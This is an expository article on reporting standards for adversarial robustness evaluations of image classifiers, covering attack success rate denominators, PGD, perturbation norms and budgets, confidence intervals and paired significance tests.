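# Reporting standards for adversarial robustness evaluations: success rates, perturbation size, visibility and attack cost

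## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests a machine-learning model under deliberate attack. Ordinary testing gives a model new inputs and counts its errors. In a robustness evaluation, the tester also alters those inputs, within stated limits, in whatever way seems most likely to cause an error. The tester then reports how often the model made errors, how large the alterations had to be and how much computation they took. Most of the methods were developed around image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture's pixel values and return a label from a fixed list.

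The best-known demonstration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave the classifier GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and GoogLeNet labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then moved the pixel values up or down by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the figures in the University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024).

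The second picture is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. The *perturbation* is the difference between the altered input and the original.

A perturbation this small works because its effects on the model's output add up across the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so this change can be large even though no single input moves by more than ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, so a model can do well on noisy pictures and still fail on adversarial ones.

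Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines with a checklist for people who test defenses, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

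*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack. The two can differ greatly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one kind of network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of about 99% but misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered with ε = .25 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1).

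### The threat model

Any classifier fails against an attacker with no restrictions, who could rewrite the model's weights or replace the panda image with a photo of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues write that without one, the claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

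An attack may be *untargeted*, where any wrong label counts as success, or *targeted*, where the attacker must obtain one particular wrong label. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to label malware as harmless and gains nothing when it labels a harmless program as malicious. Targeted attacks are harder in theory, so a targeted success rate of 60% is not equivalent to an untargeted rate of 60%. Carlini and colleagues note that, in practice, targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than running a single untargeted attack.

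*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. *White-box* attackers know everything about it, including its architecture and training data. *Black-box* attackers know little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box access also varies, since some systems return a confidence score for every label and others return only the top label. White-box tests are the usual choice for judging a defense because robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

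For images, the permitted actions are usually defined by a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Its size is measured by a *norm*, a formula that turns the perturbation into one number. The ℓ∞ norm records only the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale may change by more than 8. The limit is partly a convenience. Carlini (2022) points out in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, a look back at one of the papers that made the limit standard, that many real attackers have no need to keep their changes small and can even submit an entirely new input. But a precise limit makes a claim testable, and it also determines what would refute the claim. If a defense is claimed to be robust up to a given size in one norm, an attack that succeeds in another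 norm is worth knowing about but does not refute that claim.

### Two definitions of robustness

Once the threat model is fixed, researchers define robustness in one of two ways, and Carlini and colleagues write out both. One asks how bad things get within the budget. For each input x with correct label y, take the altered input x′ that does the most damage, and average over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x')\le \varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

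Here f is the model, D measures the distance between two inputs, and L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the formula gives the share of inputs on which a perfect attacker would succeed, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

The other definition drops the budget and asks how far the attacker has to go:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

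This is the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Many papers report the median instead.

A made-up example shows how robust accuracy relates to perturbation distance. Suppose the smallest perturbations that cause a model to misclassify five pictures are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 (in units of 1/255), where 0 means the model gets the unperturbed picture wrong. With a perturbation budget of 8, the model gets three pictures wrong, so its robust accuracy is 40%. The median distance is 5 and the mean is 6. A second model has the same first three distances, but its last two are 30 and 40. Its robust accuracy at 8 is still 40% and its median is still 5, but its mean is 15.4. A paper that reported only robust accuracy at 8 and the median distance would show no difference between the two models.

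Each definition has its own family of attacks. A *fixed-budget attack* looks for any error within a given ε, and its natural score is the *attack success rate* at that ε. A *minimum-norm attack* looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and papers score it by the mean or median size. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), who ran 102 attack implementations under common rules in their benchmark *AttackBench*, argue that these different scores prevent direct comparison between the two families. The median size can still be read as the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

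### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The most widely used fixed-budget attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as a standard test. PGD keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Training, as Mądry and Kolter explain in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, instead adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images.

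1. Choose a starting point: the original picture, or a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the picture forward through the model to get the loss, then run the calculation backward to get the *gradient*, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the valid range.
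5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds, and check whether the model's label has become wrong.

In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection of step 4. Take a pixel with value 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108.

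One round of steps 2 to 4 is an *iteration*. A *restart* is a fresh run from another random starting point, and the picture counts as broken if any run succeeds. A *query* is one pass through the model. Some papers count only forward passes, while Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes. An attack with 100 iterations and 10 restarts makes 1,000 passes in each direction per picture if it never stops early, which is 1,000 queries by the first method and 2,000 by the second. Cinà and colleagues also keep the best adversarial example found during the attack, whereas many implementations return the one from the last iteration, which may be worse.

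PGD has a simpler predecessor, the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to produce the gibbon example. It takes a single step of size ε. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that its designers had aimed for speed rather than the best possible result. Their own attack, by contrast, used 10,000 iterations of gradient descent and twenty rounds of binary search to tune its settings. Carlini now thinks their attack was too complicated and that PGD deserved to replace it.

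To test how well PGD works, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also conceded that their runs could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, and that no one can be certain an attack has found the worst example.

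### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose that after an attack a model is wrong on 60 of 100 test pictures. Anyone can confirm those 60 errors by running the model on the altered pictures. For the other 40, the evaluator knows only that this attack, with these settings, found no alteration that causes an error. There may be none, or the attack may have missed one because the step size was wrong, the run was too short, or the code had a bug. The true robust accuracy on these 100 pictures is therefore at most 40%, and it could be zero.

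*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states that if an attack succeeds on a fraction E₁ of the inputs, at most 1 − E₁ of them can be robust. This bound holds only if every altered input counted as a success stays within the budget and has the same correct answer as the original, and it applies only to the inputs tested. The perturbation a minimum-norm attack finds can be larger than the smallest successful one, but never smaller, so weak minimum-norm attacks, like weak fixed-budget attacks, make the model look more robust than it is.

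A floor has to come from a different kind of work. *Certification* means proving mathematically that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer on a given input, and the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof succeeds is a lower bound. So

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Some papers now report both bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks widely used as a standard test. The gap between the bounds can be very wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examined an ordinarily trained text classifier against an attacker who may replace words with synonyms. The attacks left it at about 50% accuracy and the proofs covered 0% of the documents, so its true accuracy against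 this attacker may lie anywhere between the two. Papers also use the term "robust accuracy" for different bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses it for the share its verifier can prove, which is the lower bound, while most papers that run attacks use it for the upper bound.

For models without such proofs, the evidence is only as good as the attack, and published evaluations have a poor record. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a set of attacks called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and used it to retest more than 50 published models without changing them. In all but one case, a version that needs slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The standard version lowered the figure by more than 10% for 13 models.

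Croce and Hein divided all of a published classifier's raw scores by the same constant. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so the division could not change any of its decisions. At the original scale, the model was so confident that the computer rounded the gradient to zero for almost every pixel. This left PGD with no direction to move in, so the model looked robust. After the division, the gradient no longer rounded to zero, and PGD found many more errors even though the model's decisions had not changed.

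### What a report contains

A full report of such a test gives the success rate, perturbation size, visibility, attack strength and cost. Success rates differ between similar papers because some are calculated over all test inputs and others only over those the model originally classified correctly. Perturbation sizes differ because the same alteration yields a different number under each norm and pixel scale. Claims about visibility may rest on tests with human viewers or only on a small norm. Attack strength can vary even between implementations of the same attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) measured how close attacks came to the best result that any tested attack achieved, and an improved form of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cost depends on which passes through the model are counted or, if elapsed time is reported instead,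 on the machine and who else was using it.

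## Attack success rate: what is counted and out of what

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Current papers use different denominators, so for a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, they can correctly report an ASR of either 50% (of the inputs classified correctly before the attack) or 55% (of all inputs).

### Three denominators

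Many papers divide by the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, do this to keep the effect of the attack apart from the errors that the model makes anyway:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{inputs right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{inputs right before the attack}}$$

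*SoundBreak* (2026), which studies audio attacks on models that also take in video and text, uses the same formula because ordinary errors would otherwise inflate the rate.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues record d, the size of the successful perturbation that the attack finds for each input, and define the ASR at budget ε as the share of all test inputs with d ≤ ε. An input that the model already gets wrong has d = 0, so it counts as a success at every budget. This ASR therefore equals one minus robust accuracy.

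*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), defines the rate more loosely, as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. The denominator then depends on how the attack was run, and may cover the whole test set or only the correctly classified part. An attack program that returns a picture only when it succeeds would score 100% on any model.

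The correct-only ASR follows from the two accuracies. Take N test inputs, clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R. The model gets CN inputs right before the attack and RN right under it, so the attack has turned CN − RN of them, and

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{CN-RN}{CN}=1-\frac{R}{C}.$$

Suppose a model has clean accuracy C = 90% and robust accuracy R = 45% on 1,000 inputs. It classifies 900 correctly without the attack and 450 correctly under attack. The attack therefore succeeds on 450 of the 900 inputs the model originally got right, an ASR of 50%. The all-inputs ASR also counts the 100 natural errors, giving 550 of 1,000, or 55%. The gap between the two rates is R(1 − C)/C, so for a fixed R it grows as clean accuracy falls.

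This derivation needs a robust accuracy that counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly both before and during the attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy this way. Accuracy measured only on the altered images can be higher, because an attack sometimes accidentally corrects a mistake. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

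On difficult datasets, the choice of denominator can greatly change the ASR. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correct-only ASR of 30.60% for a network tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The network had a clean accuracy of 41.70% and a robust accuracy of 28.94%. Its all-inputs ASR is 71.06%.

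### Which figure suits which question

*RobustBlack* (2024) uses the correct-only ASR because models differ in clean accuracy, and robust accuracy mixes that difference with their resistance to attack. That is a fair reason when the question is how well an attack works. As a score for a defense, the correct-only ASR can mislead. Wei and colleagues trained the same type of network against several attacks and tested the results on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten categories:

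| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct-only ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | 72.11% | 60.36% | 16.29% |
| NI-FGSM | 81.33% | 67.13% | 17.46% |

The network trained against NI-FGSM gets more pictures right with and without an attack, but has the worse ASR of the two. This is possible because a low ASR doesn't require high accuracy. A program that answers "cat" to every picture has an ASR of zero, since no alteration changes its answer, but its accuracy on ten equally common categories is 10%. A paper about a defense should therefore lead with robust accuracy and clean accuracy, from which a reader can calculate either ASR.

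A rate's name does not reliably indicate its denominator. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks models that recognize targets in radar images, uses "fooling rate" for the success rate among correctly classified images and notes that earlier work called it the "error rate". It also averages the rate over classes. If an attack succeeds on 90 of 900 images in one class and 90 of 100 in another, the class average is 50%, but the rate over all images is 18%.

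The meaning of "robust accuracy" can change within a single paper. When Wei and colleagues test perturbations made on one model against another, they compute robust accuracy over only the inputs that the second model got right before they were perturbed. One of their networks scores 94.65% on this measure, although its clean accuracy is 82.49%. Over all inputs, its robust accuracy would be about 78%. A robust accuracy above the clean accuracy usually means that the two were computed over different sets of inputs.

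Clean accuracy can also reveal a mismatch between a paper's ASR formula and its reported results. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated faces, defines ASR over all 713 of its test images. One detector misclassifies ten of those images without any attack. Yet two of the weaker attacks each have an ASR of 0.3% against it, or two images. Either those attacks corrected at least eight of the detector's mistakes, or the count excluded images it had already misclassified.

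### What counts as a success

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three tests that papers use for a successful attack. The model's new answer may have to differ from its old answer, from the correct answer for the altered input, or from the correct answer for the original input. These tests nearly always agree when the model is accurate and the perturbation is small. They can disagree on inputs that the model originally got wrong, because an attack that changes a wrong answer to the right one passes only the first test.

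*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision models that work on text and images, reports a "flip ASR" for any wrong decision and a "target ASR" for the attacker's chosen one, both over the same denominator. The target ASR also depends on which target is chosen. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) reports best, average and worst cases over target labels, and found that the labels the model scored lowest on the clean picture were harder to reach. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the extra perturbation a targeted attack needs is small and shrinks as image resolution rises.

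*Top-1 and top-5 errors.* ImageNet has many categories that are easy to confuse, so papers often count an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. An attack must then push the right label out of the top five. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that its defense stopped over 97% of attacks under this rule, and notes that such attacks are easier to defend against. A top-5 ASR of 3% is therefore weak evidence about top-1 errors. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) suggests recording the right label's rank after the attack, which shows whether the attack on each input succeeded for any given k.

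Excluding inputs can change the ASR. Suppose an attack runs on 100 inputs, produces an invalid file for 20 and succeeds on 60. Its ASR is 60% if the invalid files count as failures and 75% if the evaluator drops them. *DecisionRobust* states that it excludes invalid pairs and unsupported tasks.

Different defenses classify different inputs correctly, so an ASR computed only on correctly classified inputs covers a different set for each defense. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) handles this by attacking only the malware that all the compared detectors catch. This makes the comparison fair, but the shared set can only shrink as more detectors are added, and it excludes everything the weakest detector misses. Papers that use this method should report the size of the shared set alongside the ASR.

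Some models can decline to answer, and some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Standard robust error counts a rejection as an error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes another measure, "robust error with detection", which doesn't penalize a model for rejecting a perturbed input, however small the perturbation. This is lenient, because a model that rejects slightly noisy inputs may be useless. The paper proposes a penalty for rejection that is full when the input is barely altered and can fall as the perturbation grows.

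Whatever the counting rule, results on attacked inputs need to be reported with results on clean inputs. *Playing it Safe* (2019) points out that a model that always abstains has an adversarial error of 0% but a natural error of 100%.

When a system includes a detector, an attack has three success rates. Suppose the classifier is right on 1,000 inputs, an attack fools it on 800 of them, and the detector catches 600 of those 800. In the terms of *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the classification ASR is 80%, the conditional evasion rate (the share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector misses) is 200 of 800, or 25%, and the joint success rate is 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Only the joint rate describes the defended system, and it should be reported with the detector's false-alarm rate, because a detector that rejects every input would reduce the joint rate to zero.

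### Several attacks on the same inputs

Suppose attack A breaks the first 500 of 1,000 correctly classified inputs and attack B breaks the other 500. Each has an ASR of 50%, but together they break every input, so the model's robust accuracy is zero. A table that lists the two attacks on separate lines would suggest that the model resists attack on half the inputs.

Write s(x, a) = 1 if attack a succeeds on input x and 0 if it fails. The figure to report for a defense is

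$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \max_{a}\ s(x,a),$$

which takes the worst case for each input and then averages. Taking the single best attack, $\max_a \operatorname{mean}_x s(x,a)$, gives 50% in the example. The per-input version matches the worst-case definition of robustness, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) accordingly counts an input as robust only if every attack in an ensemble fails. An attacker is free, after all, to try a second method when the first one fails.

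Averaging ASR over attacks lets a useless attack make the defense look better. Adding an attack with an ASR of 0% to one with 50% lowers the average to 25%, though the model is as vulnerable as before.

AutoAttack applies the per-input rule to its four attacks. In most of Croce and Hein's tests, the combined robust accuracy was close to that of the best single attack. Against one CIFAR-10 model, however, the two strongest attacks left robust accuracies of 33.61% and 31.19%, and the combination left 29.35%, because the attacks had succeeded on partly different images.

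Individual rates remain useful for comparing attacks. *DecisionRobust* tries several altered versions of each input and reports two ASRs. The sample-level ASR counts an input as a success if any of its versions succeeds, while the candidate-level ASR counts each version separately. If one of ten versions succeeds for every input, the sample-level rate is 100% and the candidate-level rate is 10%. The choice between counting inputs and counting attempts matters even more when attacks on language models are repeated.

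### Sampling error

An ASR measured on a sample of inputs would come out somewhat differently on another sample. If each of n inputs counts once, the approximate 95% interval around a measured rate p is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When the attack success rate (ASR) is near 50%, its 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points for n = 100 inputs, ±3 for 1,000 and ±1 for 10,000. If the ASR is computed only over correctly classified inputs, n is the number of those inputs, so a test set of 1,000 with a clean accuracy of 90% gives n = 900.

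The simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. An attack with no successes in 100 tries would get an interval of zero width, as if its rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 3.7% in that case. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for attacks on commercial models that take text and images, with 100 inputs per model. An ASR of 64% has an interval from 54.2% to 72.7%. On one model, the two best attacks had ASRs of 85% and 84%, and the paper warns against reading much into the difference.

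These intervals account only for random variation in which inputs were tested, and they assume that those inputs are a random sample of the ones that matter. They do not account for the possibility that the attack was weak. If a badly tuned attack has an ASR of 20% on 10,000 inputs, its interval will extend less than one percentage point on either side, even though a better attack might reach 90%.

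### Comparing two attacks

When two attacks run on the same inputs, checking whether their intervals overlap is a poor test of whether their success rates differ. On the 713 images in *ARMOR++*, for example, the older attack had an ASR of 39.6% (interval 36.1% to 43.2%) and the newer one 44.3% (40.7% to 48.0%). The intervals overlap, and a test that treated the results as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

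On most images, both attacks succeed or both fail. Only the other 114 images, where exactly one attack succeeded, help show which attack is better. The newer attack succeeded on 74 of these and the older on 40. If the attacks were equally good, each would be expected to win about half, and a split at least this uneven would be rare (p ≈ 0.0019 by the exact version of *McNemar's test*). The newer attack's success rate is just under five percentage points higher, with a paired 95% interval from 1.9 to 7.7 points.

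The two success rates alone would not have settled the question. The same totals could have come from 274 wins against 240, which would give a p of about 0.15. A reader needs the outcome for each input, or at least the two counts of disagreements. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, keeps every prediction so that others can redo its paired tests.

The same reasoning applies to defenses. *StyleAT* (2026) compares face recognition defenses on one set of 156 image pairs. It reports that their intervals for robust accuracy overlap throughout, though its own defense is consistently ahead. This overlap does not show that the defenses are equally robust, and a paired test on those images might or might not have found a difference.

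Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. *ARMOR++* corrects for its twelve comparisons, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lowers its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0024 for an experiment with 21 tests.

### Seeds, restarts and randomized defenses

Attacks that start from random points can give different results on each run. A *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices, and repeating the whole evaluation with several seeds shows how much the ASR varies. Repeated attacks on the same image are not independent trials, so they do not increase the sample size. *ARMOR++* ran three seeds on its 713 images, took the majority result for each image and computed its intervals from 713 trials. It reports the spread between seeds separately.

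A few seeds can also be too few for a test to reach significance. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) ran five seeds per model and notes that a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common paired test, cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs. If there is no real difference, all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of wins and losses are equally likely, and the two most extreme make up 2/32, so even five wins out of five would miss the 0.05 threshold. With six seeds the minimum is about 0.03.

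An attack with restarts breaks an input if any one restart succeeds. If each independent try has a 20% chance of breaking a given picture, ten restarts have about an 89% chance of breaking it, so an ASR from ten restarts is not comparable with one from a single run. Counting an input as broken if any of five seeds succeeds has the same effect as running five times as many restarts, so a paper should not present that ASR as the result of one run.

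A randomized defense may give different answers for the same picture, so counting an input as broken after any wrong answer would be unfair. A model that is right 95% of the time on an unaltered picture has a 23% chance of making at least one error in five tries, even with no attacker involved. For such defenses, Croce and Hein took the attack that did best on average over five runs for each input, and reported the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.20 points for one defense and 0.85 for another, which they could test on only 1,000 pictures.

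### The minimum to print beside an ASR

A percentage needs its two counts and a statement of which inputs are in the denominator. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the full test set let readers convert to the other definition. The rest is what a second team would need to repeat the count: the goal, the budget, the attacks and how their results combine, the exclusions, and the number of restarts and seeds. For the example at the start of this section, all of it fits in a few lines:

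> The untargeted top-1 attack success rate was 50.0% (95% Wilson interval 46.7–53.3%), or 450 of the 900 inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The test set had 1,000 inputs, with no exclusions or abstentions. Clean accuracy was 90.0% and robust accuracy was 45.0%. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks in AutoAttack succeeds at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. The evaluation used standard settings, one seed and a deterministic model.

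For a model that can abstain, a paper should also report the rejection rate on clean inputs, and for a randomized model, the number of runs and the spread of results across them. A paper that claims one attack or defense beats another should also include the paired test and publish the result for each input.

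## Perturbation size: norms, budgets and curves

An attack success rate means little without its perturbation budget, and a budget means little without its norm. Papers use four norms. If the perturbation δ changes the n input values by δ₁, …, δₙ, then

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\ne 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

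ℓ0 is the number of values that changed, ℓ1 is the total change, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but everyone calls it one.)

Here are two perturbations of a four-value image, in steps on the 0–255 scale:

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
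| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) is the larger of the two under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but the smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1, so which one is larger depends on the norm.

### Budgets under different norms

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The usual budgets for it are 12 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞, according to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a July 2026 study of 30 defenses. These budgets allow very different changes, shown here in steps on the 0–255 scale:

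| Budget | Largest change to a single value | Change per value if all 3,072 change equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 = 12 | 255 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 = 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 |
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 8 | 8 |

An attacker who changes each of an input's 3072 values by 8/255, the full ℓ∞ budget, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its ℓ1 size is about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget of 12. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets each allow perturbations that the other excludes, a robust accuracy of 60% under one does not directly measure robustness under the other.

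Some conversions do hold, because for any perturbation of n values

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A model that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 must also withstand every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.5/√3072, or 2.3/255. A model that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031. Both guarantees are far smaller than the budgets that papers use. The factor √n grows with image size. At the common ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 size of 6.1, while the usual ℓ2 budget is 3.0.

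The choice of norm can even reverse which of two models is more robust. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary:

$$\min\|\delta\|_p=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Suppose two linear classifiers, the first with weights (3, 4) and the second with weights (5, 0), both give some input a score of 10. The input's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 10/5 = 2 for both. For ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so the distances are 10/7 ≈ 1.43 and 10/5 = 2, and the second classifier is harder to attack. For ℓ1 distance, the divisor is the largest absolute weight, so the distances are 10/4 = 2.5 and 10/5 = 2, and the first is harder to attack.

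Averaging results over several norms doesn't solve this problem. DeepSec, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defenses, reported such averages. Carlini (2019) worked out what they meant in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*. A defense with "60% robustness" would stop 60% of attacks by someone who picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45%, ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack for that norm, which no real attacker does.

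### Details that change the number

Even under one norm, the same ε can mean different things, most obviously when papers use different pixel scales. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives budgets from 1 to 40 on a 0–255 scale, which papers that use a 0–1 scale would write as 1/255 to 40/255. Converting between the two scales changes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes by a factor of 255 but doesn't change ℓ0.

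Errors from preprocessing are harder to spot. Many models subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an evaluator who applies ε = 8/255 after this step allows a change of only 2/255 in the original picture, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Similarly, enlarging a 32 × 32 picture to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel 49 times multiplies the ℓ2 size of any perturbation by seven. Evaluators should report where in the pipeline they measured δ.

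Clipping sets any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. If an attack adds 8 to a pixel value of 250 and the maximum is 255, clipping reduces the change to 5. Evaluators should therefore measure perturbation size, and check success, after clipping. Without clipping, an attack can be counted as successful with an image that no screen could display.

Rounding matters most for small perturbations. Attacks usually work with fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole steps. *DMS* (2024) explains that saving the image rounds each value up, down or to the nearest step, which can undo the attack. Suppose an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.4 of a step, an ℓ2 size of 0.087. Rounding to the nearest step erases the perturbation. If the change is 0.6 of a step, the same rounding raises the ℓ2 size from 0.13 to 0.22.

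In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), several attacks on ImageNet models reached median ℓ2 sizes of about 0.35. Spread over an image's 150,528 values, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.23 of an 8-bit step. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding values to whole steps makes almost no difference to large perturbations but can defeat attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. In its tests, two ℓ2 attacks that failed with rounding worked without it. A paper should say whether its adversarial examples still work after being saved as image files.

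Papers that report ℓ0 sizes must state whether they count pixels or colour values. An attack that changes all three colour values in each of ten pixels has an ℓ0 size of 10 if the unit is a pixel and 30 if it is a colour value. A budget of 10 pixels is looser than a budget of 10 colour values, because changing 10 colour values affects at most 10 pixels.

It also helps to report the perturbation sizes that the attack actually used. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) records the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size of every output. These figures describe the perturbations, but they are poor evidence of robustness under norms that the attack did not try to minimize. Carlini criticized DeepSec for scoring attacks on norms they were not designed for.

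### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report a mean or median size. Many attacks fail on some inputs, and an average over successes alone rewards an attack for failing on the hard ones. Suppose two attacks run on the same ten pictures, with these results in steps of 1/255:

- Attack A succeeds on all ten, with sizes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11.
- Attack B needs one step more than A on each of the first six pictures (2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8) and fails on the other four.

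| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Mean over successes | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Median over successes | 6 | 4.5 |
| Median with failures counted as infinite | 6 | 7 |

Attack B is worse on every picture, but its mean and median perturbation sizes are smaller when only successes are counted. Counting each failure as an infinitely large perturbation puts the medians in the right order.

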